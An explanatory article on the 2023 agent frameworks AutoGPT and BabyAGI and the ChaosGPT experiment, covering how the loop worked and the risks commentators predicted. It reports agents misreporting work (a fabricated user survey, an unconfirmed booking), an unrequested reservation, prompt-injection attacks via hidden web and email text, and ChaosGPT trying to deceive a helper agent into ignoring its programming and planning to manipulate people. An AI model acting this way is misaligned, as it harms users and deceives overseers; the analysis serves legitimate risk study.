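# Predicted and realized harms of the 2023 autonomous AI agents: AutoGPT, BabyAGI and ChaosGPT

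## How AutoGPT, BabyAGI and similar programs worked

AutoGPT and BabyAGI are free programs that appeared within days of each other in the spring of 2023. Each repeatedly ran a language model (a program trained on text that produces text in reply to a prompt) to pursue a goal the user had typed in. The model was usually GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. A language model is called an agent when it runs in a loop like this, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. The code around the model, which supplies the loop, the memory and the tools, is called an agent framework, or scaffold. AutoGPT and BabyAGI were frameworks and did not include a model.

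AutoGPT and BabyAGI quickly attracted attention, and people predicted that they would lead to fraud, cyberattacks and worse. Someone soon used AutoGPT to set up ChaosGPT, an agent told to destroy humanity. Whether these fears were reasonable depends largely on what the programs could do, and they worked simply enough to explain step by step.

### GPT-4 in March 2023

OpenAI presented GPT-4 as a model that takes text and images as input and produces text, though at first the public could only give it text. Its most widely repeated result was on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave a score of 298 out of 400, around the 90th percentile, compared with around the 10th for the previous model, GPT-3.5. The 90th percentile figure was probably too generous. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) cites a reanalysis by Martinez that put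 GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people sitting the exam in July, and at the 45th among those who qualified as attorneys. The exam tests single answers to self-contained questions, which is different from completing thirty dependent steps on the open internet.

OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 made up facts, made reasoning errors, and could give wrong answers confidently without double-checking them. The model also had little information about events after September 2021 and did not learn from experience. The standard version's context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, was 8,192 tokens. A token is a fragment of text averaging about three quarters of an English word, so the window held about 6,000 words, including the model's own reply.

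A chatbot with these abilities still only produces text. If a user asks it to book a table, it writes a paragraph about booking a table, then stops until the user types again. TechTarget explains that ChatGPT has no overarching goal and follows only the prompts its user supplies. To turn a chatbot into an agent, a programmer has to add code that converts the model's text into actions and code that sends the next prompt without waiting for a human to write it.

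Researchers had already developed a way to do this called ReAct, in which the model writes a thought, then an action, then receives an observation, and repeats. *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects* (Konwinski, 2023), a running list kept that April, includes ReAct, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, along with OpenAI's plugins for ChatGPT and Toolformer, a Meta project that trained a model to call outside software. AutoGPT mostly made existing methods easier to use, so that anyone comfortable with a command line could give GPT-4 a goal and watch it work.

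### One cycle of AutoGPT

The user starts AutoGPT in a terminal window and enters a name for the agent, a description of its role, and up to five goals. AutoGPT inserts these into a long fixed text, the system message, which it sends to the model with every request. Weng (2023), an early survey of agents, reproduces that text in full. In it, the developers told the model to make decisions without asking the user for help and to "pursue simple strategies with no legal complications", the message's only mention of staying within the law. They also told it that its short-term memory held about 4,000 words and that it should therefore save anything important to a file immediately. The message then lists twenty commands, gives some advice (criticise your own decisions, remember that every command costs money) and sets a strict format for the reply.

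The reply has two parts. In the first, the model writes its current thought, its reasoning, a short plan, a criticism of itself and a summary for the user. In the second, it names one command and its details, for example a search command and the words to search for. The whole reply has to be in JSON, a rigid notation that software can read, so that AutoGPT's Python code can extract the command and prepare to run it. Weng remarked that a lot of AutoGPT's code dealt with parsing this format.

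By default, AutoGPT paused for the user's approval before acting. According to the instructions in the project's README, titled *Auto-GPT*, the user could type "y" to approve the action, "y -5" to approve the next five, or "n" to quit. The user could also type a comment, which went back to the model as feedback. Continuous mode removed the pause, so actions ran without the user's approval.

After the command ran, the code added the outcome to a record of the session and sent the model a new prompt, with the system message at the top and the recent record below it. GPT-4 retained nothing between requests, so its only information about its progress was what the code had put back into the prompt.

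The twenty commands fall into a few groups:

| Kind | What the model could request |
|---|---|
| Web | Run a Google search; open a page and put a question to it |
| Files | Write, read, extend, delete or search files |
| Code | Copy a code repository, analyse or improve code, write tests, run a Python file |
| Other agents | Start a helper agent, send it messages, list helpers, delete them |
| Publishing | Generate an image; send a tweet |
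| Control | Do nothing; declare the task complete |

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's tools into those that retrieve information and those that change something. By that measure, most of AutoGPT's commands look low-risk. None could send an email, fill in a form or pay for anything, and only the tweet command directly addressed the public. But AutoGPT could also write a file and run it as Python, which in principle let it do anything a Python program could do on that computer. GPT-4's ability to write and repair code unaided therefore limited AutoGPT much more than the number of commands did.

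Short-term memory was the recent record in the prompt. For long-term memory, AutoGPT stored pieces of text alongside embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. At each cycle, the program could look up the stored passages closest in meaning to what it was working on and add only those to the prompt. By default, the store was a file on the user's own machine, but users could choose an outside database such as Pinecone instead. The program wiped the store at the start of each run unless the user had chosen one particular database and changed a setting, so a new run normally began with only the files the agent had saved earlier.

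### A headphone comparison, cycle by cycle

Kahn (2023) reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that product research was one of AutoGPT's early uses. Suppose a user sets up an agent as a shopping adviser with two goals: compare the best wireless headphones under $200, and save the comparison to a file. A successful run would go roughly as follows.

In the first cycle, the model outputs a plan to search, read reviews and write up the results, along with a command to search Google for "best wireless headphones under $200". The user types "y", and the code runs the search and adds a list of links to the record.

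The second prompt contains those links. The model picks one, a review site, and issues the browse command with its address and a question about which headphones the reviewer recommends, their prices and their battery life. A long review would overfill the context window, so AutoGPT has the cheaper GPT-3.5 summarise it. The summary is a paragraph naming three pairs of headphones.

Because of the warning about short-term memory, the model writes the three names, prices and battery lives to a file in the third cycle, and the code reports that the file exists. The model's self-criticism in that cycle might be that one review is not enough evidence, so it opens a second site in the fourth. The second reviewer disagrees about one of the three products and adds a fourth. In the fifth cycle the model writes a finished comparison to the file. It then declares the task complete in its next reply, which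 shuts the program down.

Nothing outside the model checks the work. The Python code can detect whether a file exists, but not whether the battery life in it is right or whether the model has just opened the same page for the third time. If the model never declares the task complete, a run in continuous mode continues until the user stops it or the OpenAI account runs out of money.

The fourth cycle also gives attackers an opening. The model receives the user's goals and the text of a stranger's web page as one continuous text in the same prompt. If the owner of the second review site has hidden a line on the page telling AI programs to recommend a certain brand and tweet a link to its shop, the model may follow it. This is prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text placed in a web page, email or file as an instruction. Kim and colleagues call this version indirect, because the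 attacker never interacts with the agent and only plants text where the agent will find it. In the direct version, the attacker controls part of the agent's input and adds the instruction there.

### BabyAGI's task list

BabyAGI keeps its plan as a task list managed by ordinary code, whereas in AutoGPT the model writes the plan in its replies and can revise it at every cycle. BabyAGI's user supplies an objective and a first task, and the program then repeats the same steps indefinitely. It takes the first task off the list, sends it to the model with the objective, and stores the answer in Pinecone, where later tasks can draw on it for context. In a second prompt, it gives the model the objective, the latest result and the remaining tasks, and asks for new tasks. In a third, it asks the model to put the whole list in order of priority.

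The execution agent, task creation agent and prioritisation agent in the early code were three Python functions, each of which sent a different prompt to OpenAI's models. The entire script was 140 lines long, of which 105 were code.

For the headphones, the first task might be to make a list of things to find out. The model returns a list, the second prompt turns it into tasks ("compare battery life", "find current prices"), the third reorders them, and the model answers the top one. Kahn reported that the original version did not carry out what it wrote. It could not look up current prices because it had no search command or browser, so it would have compared prices from the model's training data, which for GPT-4 mostly ended in September 2021. LangChain, a company that makes software for connecting language models to tools, built its own version. According to its documentation, *BabyAGI*,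 the program without tools produces a list of tasks but no concrete results. Other programmers soon published variants that could act on the internet, so claims from that spring about what "BabyAGI" could do may refer to software with quite different abilities.

### Who made them, and who could run them

Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023. He studied game development at Edinburgh Napier University, graduated in 2020, and then, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer, ran a business that applied real-time simulation to projects outside games. An early description presented AutoGPT as a program that would build and manage businesses to increase net worth, and the agent's Twitter account was called Entrepreneur-GPT.

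Yohei Nakajima, a partner at the small venture capital firm Untapped Capital, had seen people using ChatGPT as a start-up co-founder, a fashion known as HustleGPT. He told Kahn that he wondered whether GPT-4 could run the whole company. He shared a prototype on 28 March and published the code for a cut-down version, BabyAGI, on GitHub a few days later. The design copies his own working day. He told Fast Company Middle East that he tackles the first item on his list, adds tasks as they come up, and reorders them at night. A friend suggested the name, which plays on artificial general intelligence (AGI), but Nakajima wrote in his notes to the code that he did not mean to imply the program was AGI. He had GPT-4 write the accompanying article from the code. The text appears in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*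 and lists a "security/safety agent" among possible future improvements.

AutoGPT became the top trending project on GitHub after its release. About a year later, Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, counted 161,310 stars and 42,098 forks for it. In May 2025, Ecosyste.ms counted 21,445 stars for BabyAGI. A star is a one-click bookmark, and a fork is a copy of the code in someone else's account. Both are decent measures of interest, but they don't show how many people ran the programs or completed a task with them.

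Running AutoGPT took some effort but not much skill. The user needed Python, a copy of the code and a key to OpenAI's API, the paid service that lets other software send requests to a model. GPT-4 API access had a waiting list in March 2023, so AutoGPT's developers included a setting that used only GPT-3.5. For GPT-4, OpenAI charged 3 cents per thousand tokens of prompt and 6 cents per thousand tokens of reply. The developers wrote that a full day of development could easily cost $20.

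Clayton O'Dell, a computer science student, started AutoGPT by pasting in four commands and described the experience that summer in The New Atlantis' *Why I Fired My AI Agent*. A couple of hours cost him less than 20 cents. At GPT-4's prices that buys fewer than 7,000 tokens, less than one full context window, so most of his run probably used the cheaper model. He asked AutoGPT to find a well-rated restaurant in Lyon with a table for two. Its task list also included reserving the table with his email address, which he hadn't asked for, and O'Dell writes that it made the booking. He mentions no confirmation from a restaurant, and the standard commands included none for email or web forms, so the booking may have existed only in the agent's own progress reports.

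O'Dell deleted everything after reading the developers' warnings. They wrote in the *Auto-GPT* README that continuous mode was "potentially dangerous and may cause your AI to run forever", or carry out actions that the user would not normally authorise. For tasks that needed high security, they recommended a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one. They disclaimed liability for data loss and system failure and told users to set spending limits with OpenAI. They also called AutoGPT "just an experiment" that might not perform well in complex business settings, and asked users to share their results if it did.

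### What became of the two projects

Richards turned AutoGPT into a company, which raised $12 million in October 2023. A year later, it was selling a rather different product. In *Introducing the AutoGPT Platform*, Richards (2024) defined an agent as an automated workflow that the user designs by joining ready-made blocks on a screen. One block might connect to an email provider, and another might call a language model. Some of these agents would involve no AI. He promised "predictable task execution", which depended on a person laying out the steps in advance, whereas the 2023 program used GPT-4 to plan the steps. The original agent stayed available in the same repository under its old open licence, while the new platform's licence bars competitors from reselling it.

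By 2026, AutoGPT was again advertised as a way to delegate work. Its website offered "a team of AI experts" for research, content, sales and operations, with a coordinator named Otto. Customers could assign a job in plain words and review the result. Those who wanted precise control could still use the block-by-block builder.

BabyAGI remained a hobby for Nakajima, who told the online magazine Every that he writes code the way some other investors write blog posts. In September 2024 he archived the original and replaced it with a framework for an agent that writes and stores its own functions. His theory was that the best way to build a general agent is to build the simplest thing that can build itself. On the new version's download page, *BabyAGI*, he warns that its self-building features may not work as intended and asks contributors to be patient, since he works on it alone, "on nights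 and weekends".

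## What commentators feared in spring 2023

Warnings about AutoGPT and BabyAGI began within days of their release. Some were about the existing programs, which might run up a bill, buy something the user didn't want or follow an instruction hidden in a web page. Others were about the same loop running a model much stronger than GPT-4, and several people who gave these warnings also said the current programs were harmless. Both kinds often appeared in the same article, so it helps to note which model each warning was about.

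### Someone gives an agent a destructive goal

Users could give AutoGPT any goal, and the main obstacle to a harmful one was GPT-4's training to refuse dangerous requests. One of AutoGPT's first uses was to create ChaosGPT, an agent told to destroy humanity.

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, discussed ChaosGPT in its *AI Safety Newsletter #2* (April 2023). It judged that ChaosGPT lacked "both the intelligence and the means to operate dangerous weapons", but was worried about later systems. It called ChaosGPT an example of the "unilateralist's curse", because once someone builds an AI that can do severe harm, "it only takes one person to ask it to cause that harm".

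Suppose each user independently has a one-in-a-million chance of giving an agent a destructive goal. With n users, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n, which is about 10% for 100,000 users and over 99.99% for ten million. With ten million users, halving each user's chance barely helps, because the overall chance is still above 99%.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg coined the term "unilateralist's curse" for a case in which everyone means well. If many people can each take some risky step alone, the one who most overestimates its benefits will take it, even if all the others think it unwise. This fits the release of agent frameworks better than it fits ChaosGPT. The original BabyAGI was so short that if a developer had held it back over safety worries, somebody else would probably have published something like it.

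In May 2023, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, gave a fuller argument in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. He thought the fastest way for one to arise was for someone to build it deliberately. Hatred, cults and psychosis already drive some people to violence, but such people are rare and seldom have the means to kill on a huge scale. A public recipe for a rogue AI, he argued, would give them the means. He wrote that nuclear weapons are different because they require huge capital and expertise, and each destroys only a city or region.

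Bengio didn't expect safety training to stop such a person. Users had found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions within months, and anyone can write new instructions for an open-source model. But he added that it was "fortunately not yet the case" that AI was powerful enough to act on genocidal instructions.

ChaosGPT settled one step of this argument almost immediately, because its creator did ask an AI agent to destroy humanity. Two other steps remained open. People like that creator would need access to a model able to do the damage, and the model would have to get past defenders who had strong models too. Bengio said little about those defenders. If attackers can use such models, so can hospitals, police forces and software companies, and the outcome depends on whether attack or defence gains more.

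### A harmless goal pursued by harmful means

People with decent intentions could also set off a disaster. Bengio imagined someone asking an AI to fix climate change. The AI designs a virus that decimates the human population, because the instructions were unclear about what counts as harm and people are the main obstacle to the goal. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gave more everyday examples in *On AutoGPT* (2023), such as an agent told to deliver his coffee at 8am every day "no matter what". He thought that if a capable enough system took almost any goal literally enough, the easiest way to achieve it would be to take control of the future.

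Bengio set out the reasoning as numbered hypotheses and claims. Brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence in a machine is possible. A computer that learned as well as a person would generally surpass people, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned and read most of the internet. Developers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so they could eventually build a superintelligent system that pursues goals. If its goals didn't guarantee human well-being, it might do catastrophic harm whenever people competed with it for resources or got in its way.

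He claimed only that this could happen. He also responded to the objection that researchers might learn to align such systems, or make them act as people intend. He said that over two decades of work suggested alignment was hard, and that a small misalignment matters more as the system gets more powerful.

Bengio cited AutoGPT for one step of this argument. He wrote that language models had "little or no agency" but that AutoGPT had shown how to turn them into goal-driven systems. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and had just left Google, worried about the same step. At a conference in early May, he said his "big worry" was that someone would "wire into them the ability to create their own subgoals", as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* (2023). He expected an intelligent system to adopt control as a subgoal quickly,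 because getting more control helps with nearly every other goal. He gave the BBC a more lurid example, in which a "bad actor" like Vladimir Putin gives robots the ability to create their own subgoals (Fortune, 2023).

Programmers had already let models set their own subgoals in a weak sense, since BabyAGI and AutoGPT both had the model write its own tasks or plans. These programs could easily produce ambitious subgoals but couldn't carry them out. Their ability to do so depended heavily on the model, which OpenAI and its competitors were trying to improve anyway.

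There was little direct evidence that a language model would choose harmful means. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety cited a study in which models playing text-based games often behaved deceptively or sought power, and compared this to chatbots picking up toxic language from human writing. The study was a reason to test agents, but a game can reward deception without hurting anyone, so it was weak evidence of how a model would behave with a real email account.

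### Bills, unwanted purchases and lost files

Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that the most immediate risk was an agent accidentally running up large charges from OpenAI. He also thought it "easy to imagine scenarios where they would be difficult to control", but he was talking about where agents might lead rather than the programs people were then running.

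A request that filled GPT-4's standard context window cost between 25 and 30 cents. An agent sending two of those a minute would cost over $30 an hour, so a user who left it running overnight could owe a few hundred dollars by morning. Most requests were smaller, and users could set a spending limit. Nakajima told Kahn that he and his collaborators communicated the risk clearly.

Kahn also warned that an agent might buy things or make appointments its user hadn't intended, and an April VentureBeat report on the new agents also mentioned unintended stock sales. AutoGPT had no standard command for making payments, so these accidents could happen only if a user connected extra tools or the model wrote working code. It did have a standard command for deleting files, so it could lose a user's files without extra tools or new code.

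An accident of this kind happens only when the agent makes a mistake, the mistake affects something valuable, and the user misses it. Mistakes were common. Daniel Jeffries, a former chief information officer at Stability AI, told VentureBeat that AutoGPT's reasoning failed 15–30% of the time, though the article gave no source for the figure. He also said that "we don't really know what an error looks like", which makes review difficult. Users could also approve a hundred of AutoGPT's actions at once, or choose continuous mode and review none. AgentGPT's developers, who made a browser version, told VentureBeat that they planned to keep a log and ask for confirmation before actions as they connected it to other services.

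### A stranger hijacks the agent

Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection in 2022, explained in *Prompt injection* (2023) why tools such as AutoGPT made the problem more serious. He had tricked a translation program into talking like a pirate, which was harmless because only the person who typed the trick saw the result. Once a program can also send messages or run code, he wrote, prompt injection becomes "a genuinely dangerous vulnerability".

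His main example was an assistant that another developer had built to read and answer email. An attacker could send its owner a message telling the assistant to forward the three most interesting recent emails to the attacker, then delete those emails and the message, all without the owner clicking on anything.

This attack works only if the agent reads text that an outsider controls, treats part of it as an instruction, has access to something worth stealing or damaging, and can act without its user noticing. AutoGPT met the first condition every time it opened a web page. Whether it met the others depended on what its user had connected it to and whether continuous mode was on.

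By April 2023, people had demonstrated parts of this chain. Kai Greshake and colleagues had hidden text in a web page that got Microsoft's Bing Chat to try to extract the reader's name and pass it to an attacker through a disguised link. Mark Riedl, an academic, had put white text on the white background of his profile page, and Bing began to describe him as a time travel expert. Willison showed that ChatGPT would query a customer database through a plugin he had written and put the results in a link to another site. He typed that instruction himself, so his test showed that the model would comply with such a request, but not that an email could trigger it.

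Willison knew of no complete defence against prompt injection. He thought filters that stopped 95% of attacks weren't good enough, since attackers would look for the other 5% and share what they found. GPT-4 had a separate place for the developer's instructions, but he got around it. He recommended asking users to confirm risky actions. This would prevent the more obvious attacks, though a clever attacker might still trick a user into clicking a bad link.

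A separate VentureBeat report on prompt injection wrongly credited Willison with demonstrating an attack "guaranteed to work 100% of the time". He had used those words to describe a kind of defence he had never seen. The report also included a useful example from Dan Shiebler of the security company Abnormal Security, in which a private investigation firm uses AutoGPT to research people and gives it access to the firm's database. One of the firm's targets then puts up a website with instructions for the agent to email out everything in that database. Shiebler said the risk was serious enough to keep many companies from adopting such agents.

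Shiebler's employer sells protection against attacks, so his assessment warrants some caution, but his example follows directly from how AutoGPT builds its prompts. Joseph Thacker, a security engineer at AppOmni, agreed that there would be vulnerabilities and thought the subject "worth talking about", but did not expect "any kind of large existential threat".

### Automated fraud, hacking and propaganda

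Kahn pointed out that programs able to write and run code could help with cyberattacks and fraud. They could also produce false content and spread it across social media automatically.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, made a similar point in Time's *In the Rush to AI, We Can’t Afford to Trust Big Tech* (2023). He included AutoGPT among the threats that "continue to emerge regularly", citing its internet access, ability to write source code and greater automation. He incorrectly wrote that OpenAI released ChatGPT plugins a month after GPT-4 and that these led others to develop AutoGPT. AutoGPT came out about two weeks after GPT-4 and used OpenAI's ordinary API.

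The best reason to take criminal use of weak agents seriously is economic, because crime takes labour. A romance fraudster has to find victims, write to them, keep up the conversation for weeks and arrange a payment. If an agent could do all of that for a few dollars, one criminal could run thousands of frauds. The agent wouldn't need the reliability that shoppers expect of a shopping agent, because a fraudster can accept 99 failures for one success if attempts are cheap and failures have few consequences.

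The benefit of an agent over an ordinary chatbot is less obvious for propaganda. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #19* (August 2023) described a study of propaganda costs. Human-written social media posts cost a median of 44 cents each, while a 150-word post from GPT-4 cost less than one cent. Even if a propagandist paid staff to operate an unreliable model, total costs could fall by up to 70%. Most of that saving came from generating the text, which a chatbot could already do. An agent would cut costs further only if it could work without the staff.

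To hack a system, an agent has to find a weakness, write code that exploits it and adapt when the first attempt fails. A person using GPT-4 as a chatbot could correct it along the way. AutoGPT saved that person's labour, but it would have to detect its own errors without help from someone more competent than the model.

### Agents that nobody can stop

AutoGPT users were giving up some supervision for convenience, which the Center for AI Safety called "a step towards dangerous deployment of autonomous AI". It also said that current agents struggled with long-term planning and repeated their mistakes. *AISN #19* said that agents with strong coding skills "could spread to different computers where they're no longer under human control". Mowshowitz expected people to release agents they could not shut down.

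AutoGPT ran as an ordinary program on the user's computer, so the user could stop it by pressing Ctrl+C. If an agent had somehow copied itself to another machine, the copy would have contained only the framework, because GPT-4 stayed on OpenAI's servers. The copy would have needed a working API key to use GPT-4, and OpenAI could cancel that key.

That protection came from the business arrangement and would disappear if people could download a similarly capable model. Nathan Benaich, an AI investor, told Kahn that agents might one day run on free, open-source models as good as GPT-4. An escaped agent would then have to find a computer powerful enough to run the model and keep the computer's owner from noticing. This is harder than copying a few Python files, but it doesn't require OpenAI's permission.

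Self-improvement was similarly limited. AutoGPT had commands for improving code and could in principle have worked on its own framework, but it couldn't change GPT-4. An agent that refined its prompts and memory might get somewhat better results. Those gains would keep compounding only if each improved version were better at finding the next improvement, which nobody had shown.

Bengio described a slower route that didn't require any one agent to improve itself. Thousands of developers make small changes to their systems and copy those that work best. Companies and armies want systems that can do more without help, so over many rounds this competition favours more autonomous agents, including ones that are good at deceiving people. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had argued similarly in a paper that spring. AutoGPT's tens of thousands of forks showed how quickly people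 would copy and alter an agent. But users and companies also prefer products that they can control, and how far that preference offsets the demand for autonomy is an open question in both arguments.

### Reviewers who found the programs useless

Avram Piltch tried to get useful work out of AutoGPT and BabyAGI in April. In Tom's Hardware's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI Are AI’s New Hotness, But They Suck Right Now* (2023), he reported that he couldn't find "a single practical use case where they do a good job".

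In his most successful session, he asked AutoGPT for a three-page website for an invented web design company. The task took about 45 minutes and dozens of steps. He had specified that the company did not collect user data, but AutoGPT wrote a privacy policy stating that the company might collect names, addresses and browsing behaviour. It also advertised a team of experienced developers on the home page, though he had not mentioned any developers.

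When Piltch asked AutoGPT for a Windows tutorial, it proposed testing a draft on a sample group of users. He approved this out of curiosity. About ten seconds later, AutoGPT reported that it had refined the tutorial based on the feedback, although there had been no users and the text had hardly changed.

BabyAGI kept rewriting its task list and starting again at the first item. Its default objective was to solve world hunger, and its tasks included collaborating with governments and setting up food banks. Piltch stopped the program by pressing two keys. He blamed the underlying models for the errors and said the loop made them worse, because an agent continues after a mistake while a chatbot waits for a correction. He wrongly said that users couldn't intervene along the way. AutoGPT accepted comments between steps, though it didn't ask for the details it lacked.

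Jim Fan, an AI scientist at Nvidia, called AutoGPT a "fun experiment" in a tweet that VentureBeat quoted, and said that most of the impressive demonstrations were "heavily cherry-picked". Mowshowitz wrote, "For now, AutoGPT is harmless." He was sure that agents would eventually matter, but he found that AutoGPT had so far accomplished almost nothing beyond some reports of useful market research.

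These reviews are good evidence against the idea that AutoGPT was about to run criminal enterprises. They don't reduce the concern about accidents, because an agent that invents a privacy policy or a group of test users can hurt a business that trusts it. Prompt injection also works on an agent that is just competent enough to follow the attacker's instruction. The reviewers didn't claim that the problems were permanent, and Piltch expected better models to produce better agents.

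### Sarah Constantin's case that something basic was missing

The writer Sarah Constantin went further than the reviewers and argued that these systems weren't agents in the sense that matters for catastrophe. She accepted that a sufficiently powerful, goal-driven AI was physically possible, that it would threaten humanity's existence and that people probably couldn't stop it, but she denied that existing methods were leading to one any time soon. Mowshowitz disagreed with her essay but called it excellent and summarised it at length.

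She thought a dangerous agent needed two things that language models lacked. One was a causal model of the world. To pursue a goal, an agent has to predict the results of different actions, and it can't do that just by knowing which events tend to occur together. For example, trees sway when the wind blows, but shaking a tree doesn't produce wind. A model that learns from text is trained on many descriptions of causes but can't intervene and observe the results.

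The other was a goal that survives a change in how the agent represents the world. Constantin gave the example of a chess program, which generally can't play if positions are written down differently from the way they were in its training. A person who wants to win at chess still wants to win when the board looks different. An agent pursuing a real-world goal for months would keep learning that some of its concepts were wrong, and it would need to carry its goal over to the concepts that replaced them.

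Constantin also distinguished acting on autopilot from thinking. People do a lot of profitable work by following familiar routines, and she could imagine AutoGPT's successors doing the same. Such an agent would imitate what people already do and never come up with the surprising strategies that make an opponent dangerous.

Mowshowitz doubted that the missing capabilities would be so hard to develop. He argued that a model can't predict the world well without representing causes, so causal understanding should develop as prediction improves. He thought frameworks could supply persistent goals, at least as well as people maintain theirs, once "the whole internet" had tinkered with them for years. He was most confident that she had underestimated the incentives, because a reliable agent would be enormously valuable and many people would therefore try to build one.

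Constantin and Mowshowitz therefore disagree mainly over whether causal reasoning emerges from better prediction or requires a separate discovery. AutoGPT's failures that spring didn't settle the question, because Constantin could take them as signs of a missing ability and Mowshowitz could attribute them to an early model and a framework only a few weeks old. Constantin's argument also doesn't refute most of the smaller fears, since an agent that only follows familiar routines can still send phishing emails.

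### Goals in plain English

Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, was one of the more frightened observers in April 2023. He thought it was terrible news that people could build agents so easily, and watching ChaosGPT plan gave him his first visceral fear of AI destroying humanity. He also saw an unexpected advantage in the agents' design.

Much of the earlier work on alignment had assumed that an advanced AI would acquire its goals through training, in a form that nobody could read. With AutoGPT, the user wrote the goals in English, and the model wrote its plans and reasons in English too. A supervisor could read them, spot a bad plan and change the instructions. Herd argued that parts of alignment might therefore be much easier than most researchers had thought.

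Herd acknowledged that somebody would still have to choose a good goal, and that a plausible one like reducing suffering could be disastrous, since killing everyone would also end suffering. An agent might also misinterpret its goal, lose track of it among layers of subtasks, or drift away from it if the agent kept learning. Other people pointed out that developers might save money by letting agents reason in a compressed code that humans can't follow. Herd thought the savings would be small enough for developers to do without them.

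Piltch's example also suggests that an agent's written record can be unreliable. AutoGPT described a survey of imaginary test users as if it had taken place, so a supervisor reading only that record would have got a false account of the model's work. Readable reasoning is still better than none, but someone has to check it against the agent's actions.

Easier alignment also doesn't address the unilateralist's curse. By Herd's own account, ChaosGPT was aligned with the person who set it up. Agents that are better at following the intentions behind plain-English goals are less likely to pursue decent ends by harmful means, but they are also easier to misuse deliberately.

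### The case for building weak agents early

Mowshowitz expected agents to become dangerous but was glad that people were building them in 2023. His reason was what he called the agent overhang, meaning model abilities that nobody has yet used in agents and that could suddenly become available when someone builds good ones.

He would have preferred a world in which AI systems only answered questions. But people had started turning GPT-4 into an agent almost as soon as they could, and he saw no way to prevent it. If they would do the same with every later model, the only remaining choice was when to start. If nobody had written a framework like AutoGPT until models were far more capable, the first popular agents would have been powerful, and the public, companies and governments would have had no experience of how agents fail. If people start with weak models, agents improve gradually, and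 early incidents can serve as "fire alarms" while the damage is still small.

Mowshowitz wanted people to use the time for experiments. He suggested giving an agent the goal of collecting gold in an online game and watching whether it tried to take over the game world. He also asked sceptics to say in advance what would change their minds. One possible answer, adapted from a suggestion by the technology executive Amjad Masad, was an agent that could make money by itself after paying its own costs.

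The argument depends on people learning from small failures, but they can draw the wrong lesson from harmless ones. Someone who laughs at ChaosGPT may conclude that agents told to do harm are a joke. Mowshowitz himself expected companies to explain away alarming test results and release their models anyway, in which case the warnings would have little effect. Early tinkering also produces better frameworks. If developers learn how to build strong agents faster than anyone learns how to control them, practice with weak ones brings the danger sooner.

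Bengio proposed a ban on giving autonomy to powerful AI systems and suggested drawing the line at those "beyond the abilities of GPT-4". AutoGPT as it existed in May 2023 would therefore have remained legal, and people could still have had the practice that Mowshowitz wanted. Bengio thought that governments, including rivals such as the United States, China and Russia, could agree to this limit because a rogue AI would threaten all of them, whereas Mowshowitz took it for granted that somebody would turn the next model into an agent too.

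## ChaosGPT, the agent told to destroy humanity

ChaosGPT was a version of AutoGPT that an anonymous user set up in the first week of April 2023 and told to destroy humanity. It searched Google, failed to recruit a helper agent and posted on Twitter. People have interpreted it as a joke, as a warning and as evidence that the new agents were weak.

### The first video

On 5 April, six days after AutoGPT's release, a YouTube channel named ChaosGPT posted "ChaosGPT: Empowering GPT with Internet and Memory to Destroy Humanity". Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet fads, reports that the video's description called the program a modified version of AutoGPT. The video is almost 24 minutes long, according to Outlook Business.

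The user described the agent as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". Its five goals were to wipe out humanity, rule the world, spread chaos, manipulate people in order to control them, and live forever. The user also wrote an explanation for each goal, which Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To "Destroy Humanity"* (2023) reproduced. In these explanations, the AI wanted to destroy humanity because it saw people as a threat to its survival, and it caused chaos because it "finds pleasure" in it.

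The user also turned on continuous mode and confirmed the start despite the developers' warning against it.

Koebler (2023) described the run for Vice in *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'*. The model's first plan was to "find the most destructive weapons available to humans" and work out how to use them. It searched Google for "most destructive weapons" and found a news article, from which it picked out the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It then planned a tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons.

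Later in the video, ChaosGPT started a helper agent running on GPT-3.5 and asked it to research deadly weapons. The helper refused, replying that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT planned to deceive the helper and told it to ignore its programming. When that failed too, ChaosGPT went back to searching Google by itself.

### The turn to Twitter

The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that the model reasoned it would need more power before it could have a weapon like the Tsar Bomba, and that it could get power by manipulating people as long as it stayed within the law. The legal limit came from AutoGPT's developers, who had told every agent to avoid "legal complications". ChaosGPT's later output used the same phrase in a reminder to keep its methods legal. Its plan combined the developers' instructions with the user's.

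The account posted its first two tweets on 5 April. The first was a question about what would happen if ChaosGPT obtained a Tsar Bomba. The second described human beings as "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence" and included a promise to help eliminate them. After a week, Know Your Meme counted over 160 likes for the first and over 400 for the second. On 9 April, the account began trying to recruit internet personalities.

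A second video, "ChaosGPT: Hidden Message", showed the model choosing among its five goals. Harrison Dupré's *AI Tasked With Destroying Humanity Now Trying New Tactic* quoted the reasoning at length. According to that reasoning, destroying humanity might require power and resources that ChaosGPT didn't have. Global dominance was "inefficient", and chaos might be easy to cause but wouldn't bring it closer to its end goal. ChaosGPT chose manipulation, which it could start with the resources it had. It planned to analyse the comments on its tweets, reply to them, research manipulation techniques and then use these on social media.

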